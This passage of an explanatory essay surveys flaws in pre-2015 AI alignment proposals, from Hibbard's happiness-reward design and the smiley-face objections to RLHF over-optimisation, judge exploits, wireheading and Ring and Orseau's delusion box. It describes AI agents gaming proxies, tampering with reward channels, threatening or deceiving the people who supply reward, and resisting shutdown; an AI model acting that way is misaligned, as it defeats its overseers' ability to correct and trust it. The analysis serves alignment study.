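# Recurring flaws in informally published formal alignment proposals before 2015

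## The proposals, where they were posted, and the terms needed to read them

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers, or people in general, want. Between about 2000 and 2014, a small circle of writers, mostly outside universities, worked on it publicly on mailing lists, personal websites and forums. Several of them wrote down a goal, or a way of making decisions, that they thought would be safe for a machine far more capable than any human. Readers replied, sometimes within a day, after looking for flaws in these proposals, and they often found one. A few kinds of mistake recurred, first in proposals by people who had read each other's criticism and later in papers by professional researchers.

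### Who was writing, and where

The oldest venue is the extropians list, which dates from 1991. It belonged to the Extropy Institute, a group optimistic about life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky posted there. A smaller list split off in March 1999 for people who wanted to hasten the "singularity", the point at which machines become smarter than their makers. Its founding notice, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), restricted membership and ruled out general debate.

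The mailing list SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", came next, and many of the first proposals were criticised there. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* says Yudkowsky created the list "around 2001", but Rice's date is better because it comes from the list's own archive. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In February 2002, Yudkowsky told readers in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that the list preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

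The lists shared many of their readers. Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, sent his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) to both SL4 and the AGI list, which was about artificial general intelligence. He sent *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), a reply to Yudkowsky, to four lists at once. Writers usually posted longer pieces on their own sites, and the argument about them took place elsewhere. In 2007 Tim Freeman used his own site for a paper on inferring people's wishes from their behaviour, then defended the paper on SL4 in *UCaRtMaAI paper* (2007). Within weeks a blogger had taken up the SL4 criticisms on a third site, in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect* (Peter, 2007).

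LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Hanson started in November 2006. A test version of LessWrong went live on 26 February 2009, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. It has few AI proposals from its first weeks because Yudkowsky barred the singularity and artificial general intelligence as topics until the end of April, according to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*. Discussion then moved there quickly from SL4, as the posts of Dai, a cryptographer whose 1998 "b-money" scheme the bitcoin white paper later cited, illustrate. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads that Dai started on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and LessWrong posts from April 2009. In *everything-list and the Singularity* (2010), Dai told an older mailing list that most of his online discussion now happened on LessWrong. By the spring of 2011, LessWrong was roughly a thousand times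 as active as SL4.

### Utility functions, expected utility and decision procedures

A utility function, written U, is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows what its action will lead to, it needs an average. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*.

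Suppose action A has a 0.1 probability of an outcome worth 100 and a 0.9 probability of one worth 0. Its expected utility is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. Action B is certain to lead to an outcome worth 8. An agent that maximises expected utility takes A, although it will probably end up with nothing. If the good outcome were worth a million, the agent would still prefer A with a one in 100,000 chance of success, because the product is again 10. A very large value in U can therefore determine what the agent does even when the outcome is very unlikely, and several of the flaws depend on this.

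A decision procedure is the rule an agent uses to turn its beliefs and its utility function into a choice. The rule "take the action with the highest expected utility" doesn't specify how to work out P(*o* | *a*) when, say, other agents have predicted the choice in advance, so two agents with the same beliefs and the same U can act differently. One answer is Dai's updateless decision theory of August 2009, which picks a whole policy from the agent's standpoint before any observation.

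### Reward, the universal prior and AIXI

Some authors started from reinforcement learning instead, in which an agent receives a number, the reward, at each step and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Hibbard's essay *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* lists the working parts. One is a learning algorithm with a simulation model of the world, which the agent needs to trace later rewards back to the behaviour that earned them (the "credit assignment problem"). Another is a discount rate, which makes distant rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. In 2026 developers still routinely apply reinforcement learning to language models after their initial training on text.

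In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) distinguish a reward from a utility function over the world. An agent whose only goal is expected reward may hijack its own reward function, which is called wireheading. The goal system they have in mind instead "encodes value for states of affairs", so the agent would want the world to be a certain way, rather than just want a high reward.

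Formal work on ideal agents also needed a starting assignment of probabilities. The universal prior supplies one by treating each possible world as a computer program that prints everything the agent will observe. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), and the probability that observations begin with the string *x* is

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

summed over the programs whose output begins with *x*. (A technical condition on the programs keeps the total from exceeding 1.) A 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one, so simple worlds dominate.

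AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, combines this prior with reward. The agent first discards every program that conflicts with what it has seen so far. It then considers each policy π, meaning a full plan of what to do after every possible observation, and scores it by

Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × R(π, *q*)

where *q* ranges over the surviving programs and R(π, *q*) is the total reward, up to some fixed horizon, that π would collect if *q* were the real world. It takes the first action of the best policy, observes the result and starts again. No computer can carry this out, since no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will print. AIXI was useful all the same, because the question "what would it do?" has a definite answer. It has one odd feature that matters later. The agent stands outside the world it models, and, as Muehlhauser and Helm remark of this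 family of definitions, its own computation does not appear there as a physical process with physical limits.

### Why critics assumed unlimited ability

Critics asked what an agent of unlimited ability would do with a proposal, and rarely what the proposal would do in a machine that someone could build soon. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which uses "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, already states this rule explicitly. It says that designers may not use solutions "which rely on the AI having limited intelligence", because those may function well at first but will fail in the long run. Yudkowsky expected AI to pass the human level quickly, so he did not think the long run was far off.

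Another reason, which does not depend on any forecast, is that an agent that maximises U takes the highest-scoring option it can find, and it has more options as its abilities grow. The best score in the larger set is at least as high as the best in the smaller one, but the option that earns it may be one the author never pictured. A trial with a weak agent tests only the smaller set. Yudkowsky made this point on SL4 in May 2003 against Hibbard's idea of rewarding a machine for signs of human happiness. As quoted in Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he objected that tiny manufactured mannequins would also satisfy the goal, and that the design would "appear to work" until the AI was able to replace people with them.

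Muehlhauser and Helm turned the method into a thought experiment about the Golem Genie, which has unprecedented power to reshape reality and recognises only precise specifications. If the genie's goal is to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If the goal is to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people so that lying quietly on the ground satisfies them completely. Changing people's desires is easier than meeting them because one person's desires are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict.

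Not everyone accepted the test. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn a model of the world connecting human happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and would act on that model. Yudkowsky himself was wary in 2001 of what he called Devil's Contract scenarios, such as an AI turning the Solar System into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He observed that the story frightens us only because we all recognise the result as unfriendly, and suggested that an AI that fully understood that judgement might need no compromises in its design. The two sides disagree about whether understanding what people mean is enough to make an agent aim at it. It is not enough for a maximiser of a fixed U, because better understanding improves the agent's predictions without changing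 U. The language models of 2026 have no written utility function to examine in this way, so a result about a proposal does not carry over to them without further evidence.

### How formal the proposals were, and what counts as a flaw

The "formal" proposals ranged from prose designs to work with equations and code. *Creating Friendly AI* is a prose design of about 280 pages. Yudkowsky, its author, summarised the aim as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but said this summary was meant to make sense to humans and not to a young AI. Hibbard's proposal is slightly more formal. A passage in the SL4 exchange *Re: FAI and SSSM* (2002) describes machines whose behaviour is reinforced by human happiness and discouraged by unhappiness. It names a mathematical framework but leaves the central quantity unspecified. Freeman described a procedure in enough detail that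 Peter thought it close to what we would need, given unlimited computing power. Dai's decision theory came with equations. The most formal of these examples is a 2013 paper by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues about programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. It came with code that computes the outcome of any match between two such programs.

A proposal is formal enough to criticise when someone other than its author can work out what the agent would do. A *flaw* is a consequence of the proposal as stated that its author would reject. Critics need to check both that the consequence follows and that the author would reject it. In the mannequin case, nobody thought Hibbard wanted mannequins, but he denied that his proposal would lead to them.

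A gap in the specification is different from a flaw. Hibbard complained in his *Critique* that the Singularity Institute's guidelines never gave rigorous standards for "valid", "good", "mistaken" or "programmers' intentions". If he is right, the guidelines do not yet imply anything definite, bad or good, on those points. Some apparent gaps are already covered by the proposal. Dai asked how Freeman's AI, told to get an apple, would know whether to buy one or pick one, and Freeman answered that this depended on the simplest explanations available to the AI, which the scheme already used. Other gaps become flaws when a critic fills them in the natural way.

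Finally, a programming error is a mismatch between a proposal and the code meant to carry it out. In February 2010 Dai posted a repair to updateless decision theory under a title that misleadingly included the words "Fixing a Bug". The problem was a flaw rather than a programming error, because it lay in the procedure as stated and better programming could not have removed it.

### The main proposals

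The table also includes Rolf Nelson, who posted on SL4 and a personal blog; Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong as "cousin_it"; and Daniel Dewey, who presented his proposal at an academic conference.

| Year | Author | Where it appeared | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute site | A goal system that learns and corrects its goals by reference to its programmers' intentions |
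| 2001–02 | Hibbard | Computer graphics newsletter, then SL4 | A reinforcement learner rewarded by human happiness |
| 2004 | Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute site | Do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster |
| 2007 | Freeman | Own site | Infer what people want from what they do, and help them get it |
| 2007 | Nelson | SL4 | Deter a hostile AI by making it doubt whether its world is a simulation |
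| 2009 | Dai | LessWrong | Choose the best overall policy from the standpoint before any observation |
| 2010 | Armstrong | Institute report | Correct U so that the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a given event |
| 2010 | Slepnev | LessWrong | Choose by searching for proofs about the results of one's own actions |
| 2011 | Dewey | Conference paper | Replace reward with uncertainty over many candidate utility functions |
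| 2012 | Armstrong | LessWrong | Penalise the agent for its effect on the world |
| 2012 | Christiano | Own blog | Define U as the output of an idealised process of human reflection |
| 2013 | Barasz, Christiano and colleagues | LessWrong, then a preprint | Cooperate with another program if one can prove that it will cooperate back |

Some of these proposals were unfinished when people read them. In a 2012 thread under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a commenter recommended Christiano's posts but acknowledged that things were "still vague".

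### Why stop at 2015

By 2015, writing proposals was increasingly a paid job. From late 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran and paid for week-long workshops for mathematicians and computer scientists. According to LessWrong's history, around 2013 Yudkowsky became able to turn from community building to research, and many of the site's core members stopped posting. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, brought the problem to a general academic readership. MIRI's first technical research agenda appeared around the end of 2014. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, used a donation from Elon Musk to award about $7 million to 37 research projects. According to Rice's timeline, the Open Philanthropy Project gave MIRI a $500,000 grant in August 2016.

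Before 2015, proposals often appeared only as forum posts. The boundary is approximate, since Dewey's conference paper falls before it and researchers have continued to post half-finished ideas to forums since then.

### What the archives leave out

The surviving record is too incomplete to calculate how often proposals of this period failed. The extropians agreed to keep their discussions from before 1998 private, and only part of that material has since become public. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) indexes 130,000 public messages by some 2,000 authors over about eight years, or 256,000 with the successor list included. Most links in the messages are dead, however, and often a link is all that survives of a proposal posted on a personal site. SL4's archive was still online in 2021 but was awkward to use. When Ngo (2021) asked for a readable copy in *SL4 in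 more legible format*, one volunteer's attempt produced a single 128-megabyte page that crashed a web browser.

Selection also affects which arguments are easy to find. Proposals that nobody answered are hard to find, and those still cited tend to have a memorable refutation. Authors who maintained their own pages are better represented than their opponents; much of the 2003 exchange is easiest to read in Hibbard's replies on his university site. Some explanations never reached a list. Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect*, quoted his own earlier admission that the paper had not yet made sense to anyone unless he had talked them through it in person.

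## Goals set by a measurable sign of human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed rewarding a machine for visible signs that people are happy. He presented the idea as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply, so he feared that a very capable machine would act like a lawyer "looking for loopholes". He preferred to shape the machine's goals. Animals learn from things that reinforce or discourage their behaviour, such as food and pain, and he thought a machine could learn from human happiness in the same way.

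Hibbard proposed that engineers begin with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as their source of reward. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as values too. Hibbard suggested adding measures such as health and wealth.

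Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also ruled out any values that served the machine's own interests. None of these precautions addressed how the machine would recognise happiness, which was the part Yudkowsky criticised.

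### The messages of 2003 and 2006

Yudkowsky's message of 29 May 2003 raised two objections. The better known involves the tiny mannequins, and the other involves "euphoride", an imaginary drug that would keep real people smiling. Hibbard replied the next day that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value that moved him, and that it had never tempted him to drug her or replace her with "a doll and a tape recording". He also complained that the objection would count against any definition of values in terms of things a machine can observe.

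The example doesn't support Hibbard. He cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, and his concern for her rules out the tape recording. A machine built to the 2001 design is guided only by the recogniser's output and a few similar measures. Hibbard's complaint that the objection was broad was largely correct, but its breadth doesn't make it unsound.

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted the 2001 column and asked whether such an AI would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Near that passage, he told the story of a US Army neural network that failed to detect camouflaged tanks. On 5 June Hibbard answered that he had never proposed networks like the army's. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser that was more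 accurate than present-day humans and would not be fooled by smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory, because the AI is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky replied, in an exchange that Hibbard archived, that the AI "*is* the code", and nobody hands it that code to inspect and return if it is faulty. While the AI is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so no trainer labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, it can make such a vast number that the trainers' frowns count for little. Yudkowsky said he had chosen the 2001 text because it came from a peer-reviewed journal, and people do not hold emails written in thirty minutes to that standard. The text describes itself, though, as a column and a summary of a book draft.

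By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 symposium paper he described two sets of learning processes. The first keeps relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the "currently recognized set of humans". The second learns how to act, and its reward is happiness as the first set recognises it. On 7 June Hibbard repudiated the hard-wired version and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger one, in which the AI would recognise emotions as accurately as any human. It would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it would never gain by killing unhappy people, and it would average happiness, so that it would gain nothing by changing the number of people. It would also give unhappiness extra weight and model what makes each person happy in the long run.

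Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the revised design and the original. He argued that tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" would replace the smiley faces, this time as false evidence of agreement. The revised design is also circular, because it counts only the agreement of those the machine currently recognises as human. A mistake about who is human could therefore confirm itself.

### Telling the difference and acting on it

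The exchange conflated the claim that the machine could not tell a face from a picture of a face with the claim that it would have no reason to act on the difference. Hibbard answered the first claim. Yudkowsky had invited a reply about ability by asking in his draft how a network would classify a tiny picture.

In a message of 12 June, which Hibbard also put online, Yudkowsky conceded that even an ordinary network can tell the two images apart, because they are different strings of bits. The important question is which images the machine puts in the rewarded class. Suppose that its training examples are three smiles, labelled plus, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled minus. Later it meets new smiles, galaxies and molecular smiley faces. The training examples fit both a rule that labels the smiley faces plus and one that labels them minus. The new images give no basis for choosing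 between the rules, so the outcome depends on how the machine generalises.

Hibbard replied on 15 June that people broadly agree about such classes. A machine rewarded for agreeing with humans about them will learn the consensus, under which a molecular smiley face is plainly not a human. This is a good answer about classification provided that the reward measures human agreement, a condition that the example of the chirping speakers challenged.

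Yudkowsky expanded his side in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of examples is consistent with an enormous number of these ways. The essay also retells the tank story, in which the network learned from 100 photographs and sorted another 100 correctly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Yudkowsky had never found a source for the story and allowed that it might not be true. The counting argument does not depend on the story, but it is weaker than the large numbers make it seem. Every learning method favours some rules over others, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and counting the possible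 rules does not show that a given method favours the wrong ones.

Near its end, the essay argues that even if the AI's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly, a powerful AI would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. A better recogniser would not answer this objection, because these would be real smiles on human faces. The same is true of the drug example from 2003. Hibbard's contradiction also disappears, since the machine can understand the world very well while its reward still depends on a sign. His later papers aimed at long-term life satisfaction instead of expressions. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different error in those papers, that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and called the smiley-face argument moot.

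### The flaw stated exactly

Let V be the value the designer cares about and P the stand-in. Let F be the set of familiar cases, those on which people have been able to compare the two, and let A be the set of outcomes that the agent can bring about. The designer knows that P(*x*) ≈ V(*x*) for every *x* in F. The agent chooses

*x*\* = the outcome in A with the highest P(*x*).

If *x*\* lies outside F, the agreement on F does not limit how low V(*x*\*) can be. The proposal has the flaw when V(*x*\*) is low.

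Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the first three plans are the familiar ones.

| Plan | P, the recogniser's score | V, the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 10 | 10 |
| Tell good jokes | 30 | 30 |
| Cure a common disease | 70 | 70 |
| Drug everyone | 95 | −50 |
| Replace people with smiling mannequins | 1,000,000 | −100 |

A weak machine that can carry out only the first three plans cures the disease, and its makers see P and V agree perfectly. A machine that can carry out all five builds the mannequins. If its makers then install a better recogniser that gives mannequins a score of 0, the machine drugs everyone instead, for a score of 95 and a true value of −50. Hibbard's improved recogniser fixes the last row, but the flaw remains as long as some unfamiliar plan combines the highest score with a low true value.

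This happens only if the stand-in's error on some bad outcome is big enough to rank that outcome above the good ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if P equals V plus a constant, it is wrong everywhere but does no harm, because it ranks outcomes exactly as V does.

The agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It initially produces the first two 49% of the time each and the worst one 2% of the time. The reward is a mixture of acceptability (60%) and a spurious feature (40%), and the worst output has so much of the feature that it earns the highest reward. Training multiplies each output's probability by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is its reward, and then rescales,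 so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. If the worst output's reward is 0.1 above the best one's, the worst output is still about 22 times rarer than the best at λ = 1, but about six times as common at λ = 0.02.

### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, a designer of motivation systems for AI, revived the charge of contradiction on LessWrong in 2015. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he argued that a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are imprecise and that its reasoning can go wrong. If its makers told it that its plan to drug everyone resulted from a programming error, it could go ahead only by treating its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He added that a machine that ignored such evidence once would presumably have done so throughout its development, and so would never have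 become superintelligent.

Other readers replied that the machine need not be wrong about any fact. According to one response, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Yudkowsky expected the AI to understand the protests and to know that its programmers now saw the goal as a mistake. It would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted. Another commenter distinguished infallibility about facts from infallibility about values. A machine can be unsure of everything it believes and still have a fixed ultimate goal. False beliefs would hold back its development by making it fail at its tasks, but a goal its makers regret would not.

 

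These replies meet the charge of contradiction, but Loosemore had a better point about design. He proposed "checking code" that consults people before any drastic plan and drops the plan if anyone objects. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI whose goal was to make the programmers satisfied with the code might do this best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI would not have to consult them first. It would, if the veto takes priority over every other goal. But a machine with such a veto no longer simply maximises a sign of happiness, so the checking code is a new proposal and does not rescue the old one. A commenter also pointed out that the AI must translate its plans into human concepts before anyone can usefully object. Loosemore answered that people would refuse any plan they could not understand.

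He also thought that the frightening scenarios assumed an AI made of explicit logical statements, and he expected real intelligence to come from systems in which many weak constraints act together. Today's language models are neural networks, which are more like the systems he expected, but training them against a stand-in can still produce the flaw.

### Learned reward models

Developers commonly train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is close to Hibbard's 2001 design, but uses preferences between answers instead of smiles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the weak point as optimising against the reward model, which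 may fit the comparisons well and still be a poor target because training shifts the outputs away from those that people compared.

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the language model moved further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

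Hibbard's answer to Yudkowsky was a better recogniser, and one way to get one is to collect more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much more data helps in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, had the small model pick the best of N answers, and scored the pick with the large model. The highest gain in that score at any N grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm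 and 57.1% for a straight line.

A large judge can also fail on cases that no person would find hard. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model trained against the judge Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct stopped reasoning and produced only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently rewarded. Even a single colon could earn a reward from a language-model judge. These outputs closely resemble the molecular smiley face, since they take almost no effort to produce and the judge scores them as successes.

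Hibbard's 2004 revision, in which the recogniser keeps learning, has a modern counterpart too. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model over four rounds, each time with new comparisons of the latest model's outputs. Their language model had 410 million parameters, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds gave the best results. For most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and every variant still showed a small amount of over-optimisation after the fourth.

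Ye and Benton (2026) had more success in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, with a stronger Claude model as the expert judge. At first, each model's only reward was a grade from the same model acting as grader. Quality as judged by the expert rose, then began to fall within a few hundred steps. At its peak, training had recovered 8% of the achievable improvement for the stories and 39% for the plans. They then periodically retrained the grader on new written feedback from the expert. This recovered about 80% of the achievable improvement for the stories, with up to 20 times fewer expert samples than training directly on the expert's grades, and all of it for the plans, with 10 times fewer.

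Both experiments favour Hibbard's revision over his original design, but neither tests the chirping speakers scenario, because the model being trained could not replace or alter the judge that supplied the feedback.

The pattern is widespread but not inevitable. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports it in RLHF, in methods that train directly on preferences, and in systems that only select among finished answers. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on conditions.

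### What language models' grasp of human values settles

A language model of 2026 can readily explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person and why drugging everyone would be monstrous. Hibbard correctly predicted that machines could learn the human consensus on such cases. *Magical Categories* described the real problem as one of communication, because no set of labelled examples can fully define a category like "good". Training on human text has conveyed much more of such categories than the essay would suggest. Its point that examples may not settle new kinds of case is harder to dismiss. In Yudkowsky's example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder.

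A model's knowledge of what people value does not determine what its training rewards. In the experiments by Ye and Benton, the writer and the grader started as the same model, so they had the same knowledge of what makes a story good, but the writer still learned to produce stories that the grader overrated. Developers can now use a model's judgement of what people want as the reward, which nobody could do in 2006. That judgement is still a proxy for what people want, and developers need to check it on the outputs that training favours.

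Over-optimisation does not confirm Yudkowsky's picture of the agent. In RLHF, the training process searches for answers that score well and reinforces them, so a model can end up writing "Solution" without aiming to raise its score. The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2003 plans ahead, and behaves well until it calculates that it can win a fight with its makers. Showing that training produces such an agent would require evidence about how a model plans, which a curve of rising and falling scores does not provide.

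## Agents that can alter the signal they are rewarded by

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines an AI whose fixed goal is a "reward button", which someone presses when the AI pleases its users. He warns that the AI may go on to fill the solar system with "ever-larger floating-point representations of total reward", meaning computer memory that holds one enormous number.

Even if users press the button exactly when they are pleased, the agent still maximises the count that reaches its memory. That count depends on a button, a wire and a register, all physical objects that a capable agent can tamper with. A better recogniser would at least have narrowed the gap in Hibbard's 2001 design, but better judgement by users would not prevent this tampering.

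The 2012 LessWrong post *Universal agents and utility functions*, by Anja Heinisch, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, describes how an agent could manipulate its reward. If AIXI receives a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button, it can threaten Bob, deceive him, or get him replaced by someone more compliant. If a box computes the reward instead, the agent may be able to reprogram the box. A 2020 LessWrong wiki page credits Yudkowsky with an earlier SL4 message, filed under January 2005, arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not train it through that channel.

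One reader of Heinisch's follow-up post objected that showing that tampering is possible does not show that it is likely. The chess computer Deep Blue could not have blackmailed its programmers, however much computing power it had, because its world was limited to the chessboard. Tampering is also worthwhile only where it is easier than the task. Both points are correct, and they limit the argument to agents that can reach the reward channel and know that they can.

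### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau work out what several kinds of ideal agent would do if they could alter their own observations. They start from AIXI and split its environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a "delusion box", which the observations pass through before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box to run on the incoming observation. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any step to output any observation it chooses.

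Their reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and can set the box to show 1 for ever. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would earn full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

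*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

if not sooner. With *r* = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.67, and with *r* = 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent that is doing well honestly needs to be surer that the box exists, but enough evidence will persuade it too.

The goal-seeking agent earns 1 when its observations first show that it has reached a goal, and the value halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and using the box to fake the observations takes three, the agent will use the box if it gives the box a probability above 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it sets the box to produce something predictable. Both agents have to cut themselves off from the world to do this, whereas the reinforcement learner can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact.

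Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. Its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from output it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

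"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" then lets the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can already give itself the maximum reward, so it can only lose the program that collects it. Under simplified conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. Yudkowsky's button example doesn't include this threat to the agent's code. The threat makes the flaw more dangerous, because an agent that has seized its reward still has a reason to act against anyone who might switch it off.

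Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to artificial general intelligence. Such an agent does what its design specifies, but the design includes nothing people want from it except curiosity.

### Dewey's fixed utility function

In *Learning What to Value*, presented at the same 2011 conference, Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. His first alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, has no reward signal. Its designers write a fixed utility function U that scores a whole history of actions and observations, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent uses its current U to evaluate the consequences of rewriting U. It would therefore have no reason to adopt a function that gives every history the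 maximum score, unless the current U favoured the histories that would result.

Some readers doubted that Dewey's agent was different from a reward maximiser. In a Usenet thread that Tyler (2011) started about a draft, Curt Welch agreed that reward maximisers would wirehead, but complained that Dewey was describing reinforcement learning machines without mentioning the field. Dewey replied that a reward maximiser tries to bring about worlds in which it receives high rewards, while his agent tries to bring about worlds that score highly under its own U.

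Dewey was right that an agent maximizing a fixed utility function U of its history can behave differently from a reinforcement learner, but it doesn't have to. Heinisch pointed out that U can be the sum of the rewards in the history, which makes the agent the original reinforcement learner again. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also has a fixed function of its observations, and it uses the delusion box. Fixing U removes the motive for tampering with the scoring, but the agent can still gain by tampering with its sensors. In Dewey's main proposal, the agent learns U from evidence, which raises the separate problem that an agent may influence which goal it learns.

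### What Hibbard conceded

Hibbard accepted the general point before he applied it to his own work. In April 2012, he said in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) that the papers by Dewey and by Ring and Orseau demonstrated problems with reinforcement learning. He thought that utility functions not restricted to rewards from the environment could avoid these problems.

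In September 2012, Hibbard posted a note on the error in his 2001 column, which was that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He treats this as a specific example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter had described in 2005 and Dewey in 2011. People whose satisfaction supplies the reward are part of the system that measures it, so an AI can change the signal by changing the people. Hibbard did not credit Yudkowsky, his old opponent, whose 2003 example of an imaginary drug also involved raising the reward by altering the people who supplied it.

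### Utility defined over a model of the world

Hibbard's repair was to define utility over what the agent believes about the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which appeared in a journal in 2012, he has the agent first learn a model *q* of its environment. The model has internal states, some of which the agent may be unable to observe directly. The utility of a history *h* is then

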